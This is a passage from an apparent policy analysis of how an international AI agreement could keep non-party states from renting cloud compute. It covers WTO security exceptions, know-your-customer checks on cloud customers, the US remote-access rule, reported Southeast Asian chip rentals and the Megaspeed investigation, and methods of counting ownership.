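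The United States rejects these rulings and maintains that each member alone judges its own security measures. That view has some historical support. In 1949, the GATT's members rejected Czechoslovakia's complaint about US export restrictions. In *Export Controls Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade*, Jaffe (2026) finds early support for a powerful security exception but describes the few decisions on export controls as conflicting and poorly reasoned.

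### Security clauses in regional trade agreements

P may also have a regional trade agreement with N that goes further than the GATS in its promises on services or data. In that case, the regional agreement's security clause matters too. According to *International Trade Law in the Age of Data Securitization*, a broad clause respects each state's judgement of its own security but makes trade less predictable.

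Some agreements copy the WTO's closed list. ASEAN's *2nd Protocol to Amend ATIGA Appendix Chapter 14* (2025), which amends the Southeast Asian agreement on trade in goods, lets a state take action "which it considers necessary" for its security, but only in the GATT's categories, such as nuclear materials and arms. The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada (USMCA) and the trans-Pacific agreement (CPTPP) omit the list and allow any measure that a state considers necessary for its essential security, even without a war or emergency. A tribunal might still ask whether the state acted in good faith.

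The US agreement with Peru rules out even that possibility, because a footnote requires the tribunal to find that the exception applies whenever a state invokes it. The Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership, which includes China, Japan and the Southeast Asian states, has a narrower version in its rules on data transfers. Under those rules, other members may not dispute a measure that a state considers necessary for essential security.

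Such clauses protect P only against claims under the same agreement. If N brings its complaint under the GATS, P must use the GATS exceptions. A broad security clause in the AI agreement would not change this, because the parties can give up their own WTO claims against each other but not N's.

P could instead change its WTO commitments. Article XXI of the GATS allows a member to modify or withdraw a commitment once it is three years old. The member must first give at least three months' notice and negotiate compensation with affected members, who can demand arbitration if talks fail. The United States used this procedure in 2007 to remove online gambling from its schedule, and offered several trading partners better access in other services. P could use it to reserve the right to restrict exports of data processing. That would deal with the N-owned cloud company, but it would not allow P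 to discriminate between suppliers from different countries, because no member can withdraw from MFN treatment through its schedule.

### China's case against the US chip controls

A dispute between China and the United States could test some of these arguments. In December 2022 China requested consultations, the first stage of a WTO case, over the US chip controls of October 2022. It extended the request in February 2023, September 2023 and January 2025. According to Jaffe, China relies on the agreements on goods, services, investment measures and intellectual property, and claims that the controls are a disguised restriction on trade that no security exception can justify. In the latest extension, China objects to the presumption of approval for some other countries and to the licensing of companies with a headquarters or parent in China. A restriction on cloud compute might well use both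 techniques.

The services part of the complaint looks weaker than the part on goods. If Adlung is right, China cannot rely on MFN treatment merely because Chinese customers receive fewer services than others. Jaffe reports that China also invokes the GATS rules on domestic regulation, arguing that the US government adopted the controls without giving affected companies a proper chance to comment. Even if China won that argument, the United States could redo the procedure properly and keep the restriction.

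Jaffe concludes that, for goods, both the alleged breach and the security defence are "a surprisingly close call". No panel had taken up the case when he wrote in 2026, more than three years after the first request. China may gain more from leaving the complaint open than from a ruling, because losing would confirm the US controls and winning would give other states an argument against China's own restrictions on rare earths.

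### What a ruling is worth without an Appellate Body

The Appellate Body has been unable to hear new appeals since December 2019 because the United States blocked the appointment of its members. A WTO panel report takes effect only after any appeal has ended, so a government that loses can keep the ruling from gaining legal force by appealing. The United States did this after *US – Origin Marking*. Saudi Arabia also appealed in a case brought by Qatar, which dropped it in 2022 once relations had improved.

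The legal risk differs from party to party. The European Union, China, Japan, Brazil and others have agreed to use arbitration for appeals among themselves, so a Chinese case against an EU restriction could end in a binding decision. The United States has not joined that arrangement and could block a decision against the same restriction. Under an AI agreement, parties that accept arbitration might therefore have to offer compensation or face retaliation for a policy that the United States could continue without either. The parties could agree in advance to share these costs, though no draft treaty seems to provide for this.

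Even after a binding ruling, the losing state gets a reasonable period to change its law, often about a year, and owes nothing for the business that foreign companies lost before then. If it does not comply, the WTO can authorise the winner to suspend trade benefits of equal value. The process usually takes several years, whereas the developer in the invented case needed thirty days. N would therefore be unlikely to restore a particular training run by bringing a WTO case.

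A non-party that controls something the parties need, as China does with rare earths, could retaliate without waiting for a ruling. It could restrict its own exports and cite its own security. WTO rules forbid members to punish a breach before a ruling, but the rules are hard to enforce against any member while there is no appeal court. The European Union changed its law in 2021 so that it can impose countermeasures when an opponent blocks a case by appealing. Small non-parties have no comparable leverage, so a legal complaint may be the only pressure they can apply, even if it ends in an unenforceable panel report.

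## Checking who a foreign customer is

A cloud provider can refuse non-party customers only if it can recognise them. Banks have a similar problem with money launderers, and must by law run know-your-customer (KYC) checks to establish who a customer is, who owns it and what it wants the service for. Cloud providers have usually asked for much less. Respondents to a 2021 US Commerce Department consultation said that providers had no uniform set of questions but normally required an email address and a payment method, according to the department's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024).

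Suppose the developer in the invented case, whose home state has not joined the AI agreement, orders its 1,000 H100s through a new company registered in party P, with a local director and bank account. A provider in P that ran full KYC checks would take the steps below.

### Establishing who the customer is

The provider first collects the customer's details. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, list details a provider might ask for, including proof of incorporation, a registered office, a tax number and the names of directors and senior managers. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal for IaaS providers had a shorter list: name, address, email, telephone number, means and source of payment, and the IP addresses from which the customer uses the account. The department left out national identity numbers because it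 thought them too burdensome to verify. The developer's new company could answer all of these questions truthfully.

Next, the provider verifies the answers. It can look the company up in official registers, compare a director's passport with the person on a video call, and check that the payment comes from an account in the company's name. The 2024 proposal let each provider choose its methods, as long as they produced a "reasonable belief" about the customer's true identity. These checks work well against invented companies and clumsy forgeries but do little against a real company set up to get around the restrictions. Many registers also record what companies file without checking it.

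The provider then has to find the customer's ultimate parent and its beneficial owner, the natural person who ultimately owns or controls it. It can ask for a shareholder register, group accounts and a signed ownership chart. Egan and Heim, like the Commerce Department, count as a beneficial owner anyone who holds at least 25 per cent of a company or exercises "substantial control" over it. If five investors from the developer's home state each held 20 per cent, none would reach the ownership threshold, so the provider would have to judge who was in control.

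Owners can also hide behind nominees, people who lend their names as directors or shareholders. *Signatures for Sale* (Nielson and Sharman, 2022) examines how firms market such services and how clients abuse them to conceal ownership. Egan and Heim expected a new US ownership register, due in January 2024, to help. But in March 2025 the US Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States from reporting to it. In Europe, the EU's highest court struck down the general public's access to ownership registers in 2022. A cloud provider therefore often depends on documents that the customer supplies. Tracing longer ownership chains and front companies requires methods beyond an account check.

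### Judging the risk

Once the provider has the names, it screens them against lists such as sanctions lists, the US Entity List of restricted companies and the treaty's own list of non-parties. Software can do this in seconds, but it produces false matches when names are common or can be spelled several ways in the Latin alphabet. A new company will not be on any list of named firms, and the list of non-parties helps only if the provider has already traced the company to the right country.

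The provider also asks what the customer wants the chips for and whether it will rent them to others. It can then compare the answers with the order. A customer that asks for 1,000 chips in one tightly connected cluster for a month is probably planning to train a model, even if it states a different purpose. Egan and Heim suggest looking at the type of cluster, how the chips are networked and the hours used, all of which the provider knows without reading the customer's code. But they concede that stated purposes are hard to verify. Running a model can use as much computing power as training one, and some providers sell "confidential" computing, which technically prevents them from seeing the customer's data.

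The provider uses these answers to rate the risk. Egan and Heim propose warning signs such as unclear funding, logins from a country of concern, large data transfers to or from one, and requests for far more computing power than developers typically use for the most advanced models. Each sign has innocent explanations, so a provider has to weigh several together. A careful developer could avoid most of them by logging in through P and raising money from a bank there, and might well get a better rating than an honest start-up with foreign investors and a foreign research partner.

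### After the account opens

A customer's ownership and use of the compute can change during the rental, so the provider has to keep checking both. It can ask the customer to report new owners, compare the customer's use with its stated purpose, and repeat its checks whenever the customer orders more compute. Egan and Heim propose full checks once a customer's total computation reaches a threshold, with alerts at 50 and 80 per cent of that threshold.

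A customer can respond by splitting its work among several accounts or providers. When the United States required banks to report transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, bank customers similarly broke up their deposits, a practice called structuring that is now a crime. Providers could catch some of this splitting by cloud customers if they shared information, but competition law may restrict what rivals can tell each other. Egan and Heim point to private set intersection, a cryptographic method that would let two providers find their shared customers without revealing the rest of their lists.

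If the provider cannot identify the customer, it has to decide whether to refuse, monitor or report it. The 2024 proposal required providers to settle this in advance, including whether a customer could use the account during the checks, when the provider would close it, and how a legitimate customer that failed verification could seek redress. Allowing access during the checks would be a mistake for large orders. If the checks took ten days, the developer could use its 1,000 H100s to complete a third of its thirty-day run in that time. Refusal also has limited value if the developer can place the same order with a competitor, which is one reason to report refusals to an authority that can warn other providers.

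Finally, the provider keeps records of the evidence it saw, how it checked it and how it resolved any discrepancies. The 2024 proposal would have required providers to keep these records for two years after the customer last used or closed the account. US banks keep similar records for five years. Two years seems short for a treaty, because inspectors might not discover an illegal model until its developer has used it for some time. Egan and Heim also propose that providers record the large orders they refuse. An investigator could use those records to see who had been looking for computing power and where else to ask.

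### Putting the duty on the cloud provider

Egan and Heim wanted the US government to require these checks only of providers whose customers buy very large amounts of computing power. They suggested starting at the total FLOP used to train models such as GPT-4, whose training cost they put at about $50 million. That threshold would have covered only a handful of models at the time. They argued that customers on that scale usually negotiate with a sales team anyway, so the provider already has a chance to ask questions before it delivers anything.

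They opposed a blanket ban on Chinese customers because it would take business from US providers and encourage China to build its own capacity or rent elsewhere. They saw cloud access as a chance for narrower controls, initially on companies on the Entity List, because providers can cut off a rental. An AI agreement that excluded every customer from a non-party state would use their procedure for a policy they advised against.

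The Commerce Department's proposal of 29 January 2024 covered far more accounts. It applied to US providers of infrastructure as a service and their US resellers, with no minimum size, and included free trials. Providers would have had to collect basic details from every customer but verify only foreign customers and foreign beneficial owners. Each year they would have had to certify their procedures to the department and state how often they had failed to verify a foreign customer. They would also have had to report when foreigners trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. If a foreign reseller failed to run adequate checks, they would have had to end the relationship within 30 days.

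Another part of the proposal came closer to a country-based restriction. It would have let the Secretary of Commerce prohibit or place conditions on accounts for customers in a foreign jurisdiction if many people there were using US cloud services for malicious cyber activity. The Secretary would first have had to investigate, consult other departments and consider the harm to legitimate business. A treaty could adopt the same procedure for a non-party whose companies repeatedly hid their identities.

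The proposal also had a large gap, because it did not count foreign subsidiaries of US providers as US providers. A US cloud company could have run the full checks in Virginia while its Malaysian subsidiary ran none.

The proposed rule rested on two executive orders. President Trump's order of January 2021 covered identity checks, and President Biden's order of October 2023 added AI training and foreign resellers. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, before the Commerce Department had issued a final rule. That removed the basis for the provisions most relevant to an AI agreement, although the 2021 order was still in place.

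### Making the chip seller ask

The US remote-access rule deals with the same customers through the companies that sell chips and servers. A seller needs a licence if it has "knowledge" that a data centre will exceed the rule's threshold for covered companies. Under Note 3 to § 744.24(a)(1), quoted by National Law Review, a seller that wants to show it lacks this knowledge must obtain information about the data centre's KYC checks and be able to give that information to BIS. The checks must cover whether persons located or headquartered in the listed countries directly or indirectly own or control any of the data centre's customers.

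Under Note 3, a data centre raises a red flag by "declining or being unable to provide information sufficient to verify compliance". BIS then presumes that the seller has knowledge unless the seller resolves the flag before going ahead. The note thus reverses the usual incentive to ask few questions. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) describes data centres outside the United States as "expected to screen" their customers, even where local law does not require it. Those that don't may find it hard to buy chips.

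This design needs few enforcers, since a small number of companies supply most advanced chips, and it works in countries that have no KYC law for cloud providers. But the seller learns about a data centre's customers second-hand, at the time of the sale. If the operator gives false but plausible answers, the seller may have no reason to doubt them, and both make money if the sale goes through. The operator would still need BIS's permission to serve covered companies above the threshold, but BIS could act on a violation only if it found out about it. An operator that already has all the chips it wants has less reason to cooperate than one that is still expanding.

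An AI agreement could use both designs. Parties can impose KYC duties on providers in their own territory, where inspectors can see the records. For data centres in non-parties, the few states that control chip exports could require chip sellers to collect the operator's checks on its customers. The seller should also have to repeat its questions at fixed intervals, not just before each new order, for as long as it supplies spare parts or software to the site.

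### How well such checks work

Researchers have run large experiments on KYC checks by firms that set up companies for clients. International standards require these firms to obtain identity documents from their clients, who could otherwise hide behind the companies, much as the developer in the example does. The political scientists Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as consultants and asked 1,264 such firms in 182 countries for confidential incorporation. In all, the team used 21 fictitious identities to send 7,456 emails to 3,771 firms in 180 countries, according to *The Truth Behind Anonymous Shell Companies*, a brief from the governance research network EGAP. They varied the content of the emails at random so that they could attribute differences in the replies to the wording.

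In 2012 the team reported that in 48 per cent of the replies the firm did not ask for proper identification, and in 22 per cent it did not ask for any identity documents. Some of these firms might have asked for documents later, before completing a sale. Even so, a buyer who wanted an untraceable company would have needed to send only a few emails to find a willing firm.

The researchers were surprised to find that firms in tax havens followed the rules significantly more often than firms in the mostly rich OECD countries, according to *Results from the First International Field Experiment on Corporate Transparency* (2014), a summary from the *American Journal of Political Science*. In a related experiment with 1,639 firms in 176 countries, Allred, Findley and colleagues also found that firms in OECD countries complied less (*Anonymous shell companies*, 2017). EGAP suggests that compliance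 depends heavily on how vigilantly host governments regulate and audit the firms. The parties to an AI agreement therefore shouldn't assume that providers in wealthy member countries with long-established regulators need less auditing.

Firms also complied less often when the supposed customer offered to pay a premium. Cloud providers may face a stronger temptation, because a customer that rents 1,000 advanced chips is worth far more than one that buys a shell company. But a cloud provider can observe its customer for months, which gives it more chances to notice something wrong than a firm that sells shell companies and may deal with each client only once.

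The researchers repeated the experiment in 2020–2021, bringing the total to over 12,000 requests (Findley 2022). Findley compares the results with data on how countries had tightened their rules and reports that the two initially agreed in some important areas. This gives at least some reason to think that better rules change what firms do.

The history of bank regulation suggests that rules also need penalties. Egan and Heim recount that from 1972 to 1985 US regulators did not enforce the reporting duties in the Bank Secrecy Act, and few banks complied. Reports rose sharply after the government fined the Bank of Boston $500,000 in 1985.

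A treaty secretariat could test cloud providers in the same way, by placing 200 disguised orders with randomly chosen providers and counting how many the providers caught. If they caught 160, or 80 per cent, the true rate would probably lie within about six percentage points of that. The secretariat would also need to know how often providers wrongly flagged legitimate customers. Two hundred ordinary orders would be too few to measure this, because a 1 per cent error rate would produce only about two mistakes. The secretariat could instead review a large sample of the providers' past flags. It would need each party's consent to run such tests lawfully, and probably a rule that protects providers from punishment for a single failed test.

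### Why a good check can produce mostly false alarms

Suppose providers in party states have 1,000,000 foreign accounts, and disguised non-party customers hold 1,000 of them. A KYC check catches 80 per cent of the disguised accounts and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others. These figures are invented, but they show how strongly the results depend on which accounts providers check. The right-hand column shows the results of applying the same check only to the 2,000 largest accounts, 40 of which are disguised.

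| | All foreign accounts | Large accounts only |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts checked | 1,000,000 | 2,000 |
| Disguised accounts | 1,000 | 40 |
| Disguised accounts caught | 800 | 32 |
| Legitimate accounts flagged | 9,990 | About 20 |
| Share of flags that are right | 7% | 62% |
| Disguised accounts missed | 200 | 8 |

The check is equally accurate in both columns. Its flags are right far more often among large accounts because 2 per cent of those are disguised, compared with 0.1 per cent of all accounts. If *p* is the share of disguised accounts, *c* the share of them that the check catches and *f* the share of legitimate accounts that it wrongly flags, the share of flags that are right is:

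*pc* ÷ (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Across all foreign accounts, the share of flagged accounts that are actually disguised is 0.0008 ÷ (0.0008 + 0.00999), or about 7 per cent. Catching every disguised account would raise this share only to 9 per cent, while cutting the rate of wrongful flags from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent would raise it to 44 per cent. A regulator that judges providers only by how many disguised customers they catch will therefore push them to flag too many people.

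If each flag takes five hours to investigate, checking all the accounts creates about 54,000 hours of work, enough for thirty full-time staff, while checking only the large accounts creates about 260 hours. When only one flag in fourteen is right, providers should respond with further questions, because automatic refusal would cut off more than twelve legitimate customers for each disguised one. For large accounts, providers can reasonably hold the order until someone has investigated.

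This favours a high threshold for full checks. But a high threshold leaves the other 960 disguised accounts unexamined, and one developer may control many of them. If each account could use 63 H100s without a licence, a developer with sixteen accounts could use 1,008 H100s, enough for many separate experiments.

Providers should therefore collect basic details from all customers, mainly to find accounts that share an owner, a payment method or an internet address, and fully verify only large accounts and groups of linked accounts. Egan and Heim similarly suggested light checks under the 2021 executive order and thorough ones for developers of the most advanced models. They expected most customers to be either far below the threshold or well above it, so relatively few honest customers would be close enough to it to be fully checked by mistake.

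The 80 per cent figure is also an average across different kinds of customers. A check is more likely to catch a small firm that lies about its address than a government laboratory with lawyers and a genuine company in P. The eight large accounts that the check misses may well include the customers the parties most want to stop. Since there are only 2,000 large accounts, a public authority could investigate some of them at random, as Egan and Heim propose, without waiting for a check to flag them.

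### The cost to small providers

The Commerce Department estimated that its 2024 proposal would affect between 25 and 1,837 companies. The lower figure counts the main US providers, and the upper one adds all 1,812 US telecommunications resellers. Most of these resellers probably don't resell cloud services, and 99 per cent have 500 employees or fewer. The department expected a manager to need about two weeks to design a programme for checking customers, and between half a week and two weeks for each later update. A large provider would hardly notice this extra work, but a company with ten employees might.

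Egan and Heim thought the burden of checking customers would be light because only a few large, well-funded providers offered enough computing power. That argument is less convincing under a threshold such as 12 million TPP, which an operator can exceed with 95 servers. Experience in the financial sector suggests the checks could be expensive. Financial firms worldwide spent an estimated $274.1 billion in 2022 on compliance with rules against financial crime.

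For large orders, though, a check costs little compared with the service. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, the developer's 720,000 GPU-hours would cost $1.44 million, and a thorough $5,000 investigation would add about 0.35 per cent. The same investigation would not be worthwhile for a customer who spends $50 a month, which is another reason to limit full checks to large accounts.

Small providers could also share the work. The 2024 proposal allowed US resellers to adopt their supplier's checking programme by agreement. An AI agreement could go further and let a public authority issue a certificate that every provider accepts, so that a customer proves its identity and ownership only once. That would save money, but if the authority certified a disguised customer by mistake, every provider would accept it.

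Some respondents to the 2021 consultation warned that restrictions would drive customers to foreign competitors. A treaty would reduce that risk among its parties, because they would all apply the same checks. Customers could still move to providers in states outside the treaty, and honest customers who dislike paperwork might do so as readily as customers who hide their identity.

### Privacy

A full KYC file on a company can include the home addresses, birth dates and identity numbers of its owners. Thieves would want these files, and so would governments looking for dissidents who have set up businesses abroad. The 2024 proposal would have limited access to people with a need to know, but each provider would still have held its own collection. With a central certificate, most providers could avoid holding personal documents. They would only need to know that the certificate was valid,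 how much computing power it allowed and when it expired.

The checks need not expose the customer's work. Egan and Heim's proposal relies on chip types and chip hours, which providers already record for billing, and does not require access to data or code. This protects customers reasonably well but leaves the provider unsure what the customer is using the chips for.

Seller-based checks may also require a data centre to give the seller information about its own customers. This is a problem if the seller also does business with the data centre's competitors, or if local privacy law forbids the data centre to disclose names. If the data centre refuses, the seller faces the presumption of knowledge. Note 3 refers to sufficient information about the data centre's checks, so it may be enough for the data centre to describe its procedure, give the total TPP that covered companies use and provide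 an independent auditor's confirmation. BIS could remove much of the conflict by stating that this is enough.

### Discrimination by nationality

Even if the restriction is based on headquarters and ownership, a customer's risk rating can still depend on nationality. Egan and Heim would have providers collect the nationality of key personnel and owners. Their possible warning signs include a senior manager's current affiliation with a research institution in a country of concern and a board with significant ties to one. A provider that fears a fine may find it easier to turn away everyone with such a connection. Banks have similarly closed the accounts of whole groups of customers, such as charities and money-transfer firms, to avoid assessing them individually.

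Even if the connection predicts disguise, as providers might argue, it can still be a poor reason to refuse people. Suppose 400 of the 2,000 large accounts have a director born in a non-party, and 30 of the 40 disguised accounts are among them. Refusing all 400 would stop 30 disguised customers and 370 legitimate ones, and would miss the other ten disguised customers. The ordinary check in the table catches 32 disguised customers and wrongly flags about 20 legitimate ones.

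A treaty could allow a provider to ask more questions of a customer with a current tie to a non-party government, employer or owner, but forbid it to refuse anyone because of birthplace, ethnicity or citizenship alone. Customers should get a reason for a refusal and a quick appeal to someone outside the provider, though the provider could withhold evidence that would expose an investigation. Regulators should also compare wrongful flags across nationalities to measure discrimination, but this requires someone to record customers' nationality, which reduces their privacy.

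## Tracing compute through subsidiaries, resellers and third countries

An identity check shows who is placing the order, but someone else may use the chips. If a provider in party P refuses the developer in the invented case, another company could rent the same 1,000 H100s for the developer and answer every question truthfully without the provider learning who will use them.

The chips may also leave the data centre. According to National Law Review, Chinese companies that could not lawfully buy advanced chips had three ways to get computing power before November 2026: renting chips in another country, having chips diverted to them through another country, or designing their own and having a foreign factory make them. Foreign manufacturing does not involve cloud services, but rental and diversion are hard to tell apart from outside. A company that rents out computing power has a good reason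 to order thousands of chips, and its suppliers may not know whether the chips are still in the data centre a year later.

### Five routes to a refused service

| Route | Typical sign | Rule that answers it |
|---|---|---|
| Subsidiary in a party | Group accounts or company filings name a non-party parent | A test of ownership or ultimate parent |
| Affiliate in a third state | Money, staff and logins come mostly from the rest of the group | Treating the whole group as one customer |
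| Reseller or chain of resellers | The reseller cannot say who uses a large block of capacity | A duty to identify the end customer, binding every reseller in the chain |
| Front company | A new company with little business of its own places a very large order | Beneficial-ownership checks, inspections and penalties for false statements |
| Orders spread over many providers | Accounts at different providers share an owner or a payer | Shared records, and one total per customer |

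Renting through a subsidiary or an affiliate usually involves no deception. If the law restricts customers only by location, a Chinese company's Singapore branch can rent in its own name without breaking any rule. To prevent this, the law has to define the branch as a non-party customer; better checks would not help. An affiliate in a third state is harder to deal with than a subsidiary in P, because P's courts can order the subsidiary to hand over its accounts but have little power over the affiliate.

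A front company depends on lying about who controls it or who will use the chips. An honest reseller can be just as much of a problem as a dishonest one if it never asks who its customers are.

### The reported rentals

The best-known rentals to Chinese companies relied on ordinary contracts. In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that INF Tech, a Shanghai AI company, was to use about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia. Nvidia had sold the chips to Aivres, a California server maker. Aivres then sold 32 racks of servers for about $100 million to the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat, which bought them to rent to INF Tech. Inspur, a Chinese firm on the US Entity List, reportedly owned about a third of Aivres. INF Tech said that it did no military research and followed US export rules.

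By the National Law Review's figures, each of those racks has a TPP of 2,592,000, so all 32 have a combined TPP of about 83 million, nearly seven times the threshold in the US remote-access rule. At 40 per cent of peak speed, the chips could reach the Scher draft's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in less than six days.

Larger Chinese companies rented compute in the same region. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, were training their newest models in Southeast Asian data centres that non-Chinese companies owned and ran. In March 2026 the Wall Street Journal described a plan for ByteDance to use about 36,000 Blackwell chips in Malaysia through a company called Aolani Cloud. The hardware would cost over $2.5 billion. The full plan would give ByteDance about 1.3 billion TPP, or 108 times the threshold.

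The Financial Times reported in December 2025 that Tencent, which owns the messaging service WeChat, had gained access to Blackwell chips through Datasection, a Japanese company that had moved from marketing services into data centres. Datasection's deals were worth over $1.2 billion and covered about 15,000 chips. Much of that capacity was for Tencent, reportedly through an intermediary.

These figures come from newspapers, which relied partly on unnamed sources, and no court or regulator has tested them. They also do not show that anyone broke the law. Legal 500 concludes from BIS's advice of 2009 and 2014 that US controls did not bar such rentals before November 2026. The politicians who wanted to ban the rentals agreed, including Representative Michael Lawler, who introduced the Remote Access Security Act. He told Congress that controls on physical exports did not apply to remote access,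 according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*.

The main doubt comes from BIS's new reading of its 2023 rule, under which the rule already covered any Chinese company using more than half of a data centre's capacity. Holland & Knight quote BIS as saying that the older control "is not, and has never been limited" to chips sent to the Chinese company itself. If INF Tech was the only user of the Indonesian servers, and those servers made up most of the data centre's capacity, BIS could argue that the sale to Indosat needed a licence. The published reports do not give each customer's share of capacity at each data centre, so nobody outside the companies can apply that test.

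### Megaspeed

US authorities suspect Megaspeed International, a Singapore cloud company, of sending Nvidia chips to China, a more serious matter than renting computing power to Chinese companies. Megaspeed also does the latter, from data centres in Southeast Asia, including Malaysia, according to the Korea Times. Infobae's *El Departamento de Justicia de EEUU citó a Nvidia como testigo* (2026) calls it the biggest buyer of Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. US media, citing intelligence sources, put the shipments through Megaspeed and its Malaysian subsidiary at $7.5 billion at least, according to Kommersant's *Хуанг каялся, но не сдавался*.

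The US Commerce Department opened an investigation into Megaspeed in 2024 after noticing signs of possible diversion. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to the company. In June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and US agents and Singapore law enforcement inspected the company and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The US Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. According to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026), the two departments published this account only in November 2026.

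*Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal* (Greenwood and Cameron, 2026) reports that Singapore had started its own investigation in February 2025 into possible false declarations about server purchases. The servers had passed through Singapore to Malaysia and may then have gone elsewhere, contrary to what the exporter had declared. Singapore can punish lies to its own authorities whatever its view of US export controls.

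By early December 2026 the main claims stood as follows.

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Megaspeed diverted chips to China | Under US criminal investigation; Megaspeed says its business is lawful |
| Alice Huang made false declarations about server purchases | Singapore police found insufficient evidence |
| She played down her role in the company | Police warned her for knowingly giving inaccurate information |
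| Megaspeed and six other people committed offences in Singapore | Still under investigation |
| The Megaspeed companies pose a "significant risk" of diversion | The US government's reason for restricting exports to them, not a finding that chips were diverted |

Megaspeed says Alice Huang left on 30 August 2025. In early December, according to a CNN report relayed by HeadTopics' *FBI investiga a Alice Huang y Megaspeed por contrabando de chips Nvidia*, US prosecutors were considering charges against people linked to the company, but it was unclear whether they would charge her.

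In a related case, Singapore has charged Li Ming, a Chinese associate of hers who is free on bail, with misleading the server maker Super Micro about who was buying its equipment and where it was going. The charges do not name Megaspeed, but Monitorul de Galati's *Megaspeed, investigată de autoritățile americane pentru posibilul transfer ilegal de cipuri Nvidia* cites the Wall Street Journal's sources as saying he had a large part in running it. Super Micro says Megaspeed was never its customer.

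Nvidia is a witness in the US case, not a target. The US attorney general, Todd Blanche, says his department has no evidence of unlawful conduct by the company. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified to a House committee on 1 December. According to the committee's Republican leaders, cited in RMF24's *Nie tylko Huang. Prokuratura wzywa przedstawicieli Nvidii do złożenia zeznań*, he said he did not remember how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed. The remote-access rule relies heavily on what sellers know about their customers, so someone at the seller needs to know such figures, though a chief executive may well not.

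The Commerce Department did not add Megaspeed to its Entity List until 23 November 2026, seventeen months after the inspection. It listed Megaspeed and six other companies, all in Singapore, Malaysia or Thailand. They now need a licence for any item under US export jurisdiction, and applications face a presumption of denial. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) notes that the listing does not state that any diversion occurred.

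Some of the delay may have been political. The Business Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed chip firm linked to Nvidia scandal* reports that the department had added nobody to the list since October 2025 and had held off on adding more than 100 other companies to avoid tension with China. President Trump suggested that his commerce secretary might have delayed action on Megaspeed for the same reason. Parties to an AI agreement would face similar pressure whenever they had to name a company from a powerful non-party.

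Chris McGuire, a former export-control official at the US National Security Council, thinks the listing will have almost no effect. According to HeadTopics' *US-Sanktionen* (2026), he objects that BIS did not apply its special rule on foreign-made products to Megaspeed, even though most advanced chips are made in Taiwan. The gap may be smaller than he suggests, because A&O Shearman note that BIS kept a separate rule covering foreign-made advanced chips worldwide, and since 19 November most sales of these chips to Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand have needed a licence anyway.

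### Three ways to count ownership

Ownership tests can give different results even when the provider has found every shareholder. Suppose company C wants to rent the 1,000 H100s. A holding company, H, owns 60 per cent of C. Two firms from non-party N, A and B, own 30 per cent and 25 per cent of H respectively. C and H both have their headquarters in a third state that has joined the agreement.

One method adds up the non-party shares at each level and counts a company as non-party if they total at least half. A and B together own 55 per cent of H, so H counts as a non-party company. H owns 60 per cent of C, so C counts as one too.

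Another method multiplies the shares along the chain:

0.60 × (0.30 + 0.25) = 0.33

By this method non-party firms own only a third of C, and a 50 per cent rule misses it.

An ultimate-parent test identifies the company at the top of the ownership chain. Neither A nor B holds a majority stake in H, so the test would probably identify H as the ultimate parent, and H is headquartered in a state that is party to the agreement. C has no parent from a non-party state.

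Existing laws use all three methods. Most of these laws concern named people and companies, so the table assumes that A and B are both on the relevant list.

| Regime | Test | Result for C |
|---|---|---|
| US Treasury sanctions | 50 per cent or more, adding listed owners together at each level | Caught |
| BIS's Affiliates Rule | Much the same, for companies on BIS's lists | Caught when the rule is in force |
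| EU asset freezes | 50 per cent or more, normally adding listed owners together, or control | Probably caught |
| UK asset freezes | More than 50 per cent, or control; listed owners added together only if linked, for example by a joint arrangement | Missed unless A and B are linked or one of them controls H |
| EU money-laundering rules from July 2027 | Shares multiplied along the chain, to find people with 25 per cent or more | A has 18 per cent and B has 15, so an owner behind either would be missed on shares alone |
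| US remote-access rule | Headquarters of the customer and its ultimate parent | Probably missed |

The ownership checks expected of data centres under the remote-access rule should still reveal A and B, even if C turns out not to need a licence.

Multiplication measures A and B's share of C's profit. For a restriction on computing power, it matters more who can tell C what to train and where to send the model. Whoever controls H can outvote C's other shareholders, so counting level by level is the better guide. But it assumes that A and B act together, and they may be rivals.

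It also has a sharp cutoff. If B sold 6 per cent of H, the combined non-party share would fall to 49 per cent and C would no longer be covered, although it would probably be run much as before. Aivres shows the same weakness. Inspur's reported one-third share is well below 50 per cent, so Inspur's Entity List status would not have extended to Aivres through that holding alone.

BIS suspended its Affiliates Rule until 9 November 2026 under an agreement with China, so the rule applies from 10 November unless BIS extended the suspension. The Megaspeed listings two weeks later do not show whether the rule is in force, because BIS can list a company that an ownership rule already covers. Exporters need to check the current regulations to find out.

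An AI agreement's restriction would cover whole countries, so adding up every shareholder from every non-party could turn an ordinary listed company into a non-party customer without anyone intending it. The company might not even know, since investors often hold shares through banks and funds. A workable test could add together only holdings of 10 per cent or more, with a separate check on whether a non-party owner can appoint most of the board or veto major decisions. Customers caught by the ownership test but showing no sign of non-party control could apply for a licence.

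### Passing duties down to resellers

The remote-access rule covers access "through an intermediary", according to National Law Review's summary. Selling to a Chinese customer through a reseller therefore does not remove the licence requirement, though the data centre will find it harder to know that the requirement applies.

BIS tries to extend the duty to whoever receives the chips. A supplier that ships covered chips without a licence must tell the recipient to follow BIS's guidance on knowing customers, as well as warning it about later changes of use, as National Law Review explains. Jones Day adds that the supplier must explain who would need the licence. These notices come with the chips, so a reseller that rents capacity does not receive them and learns of the rule only if the data centre writes it into their contract.

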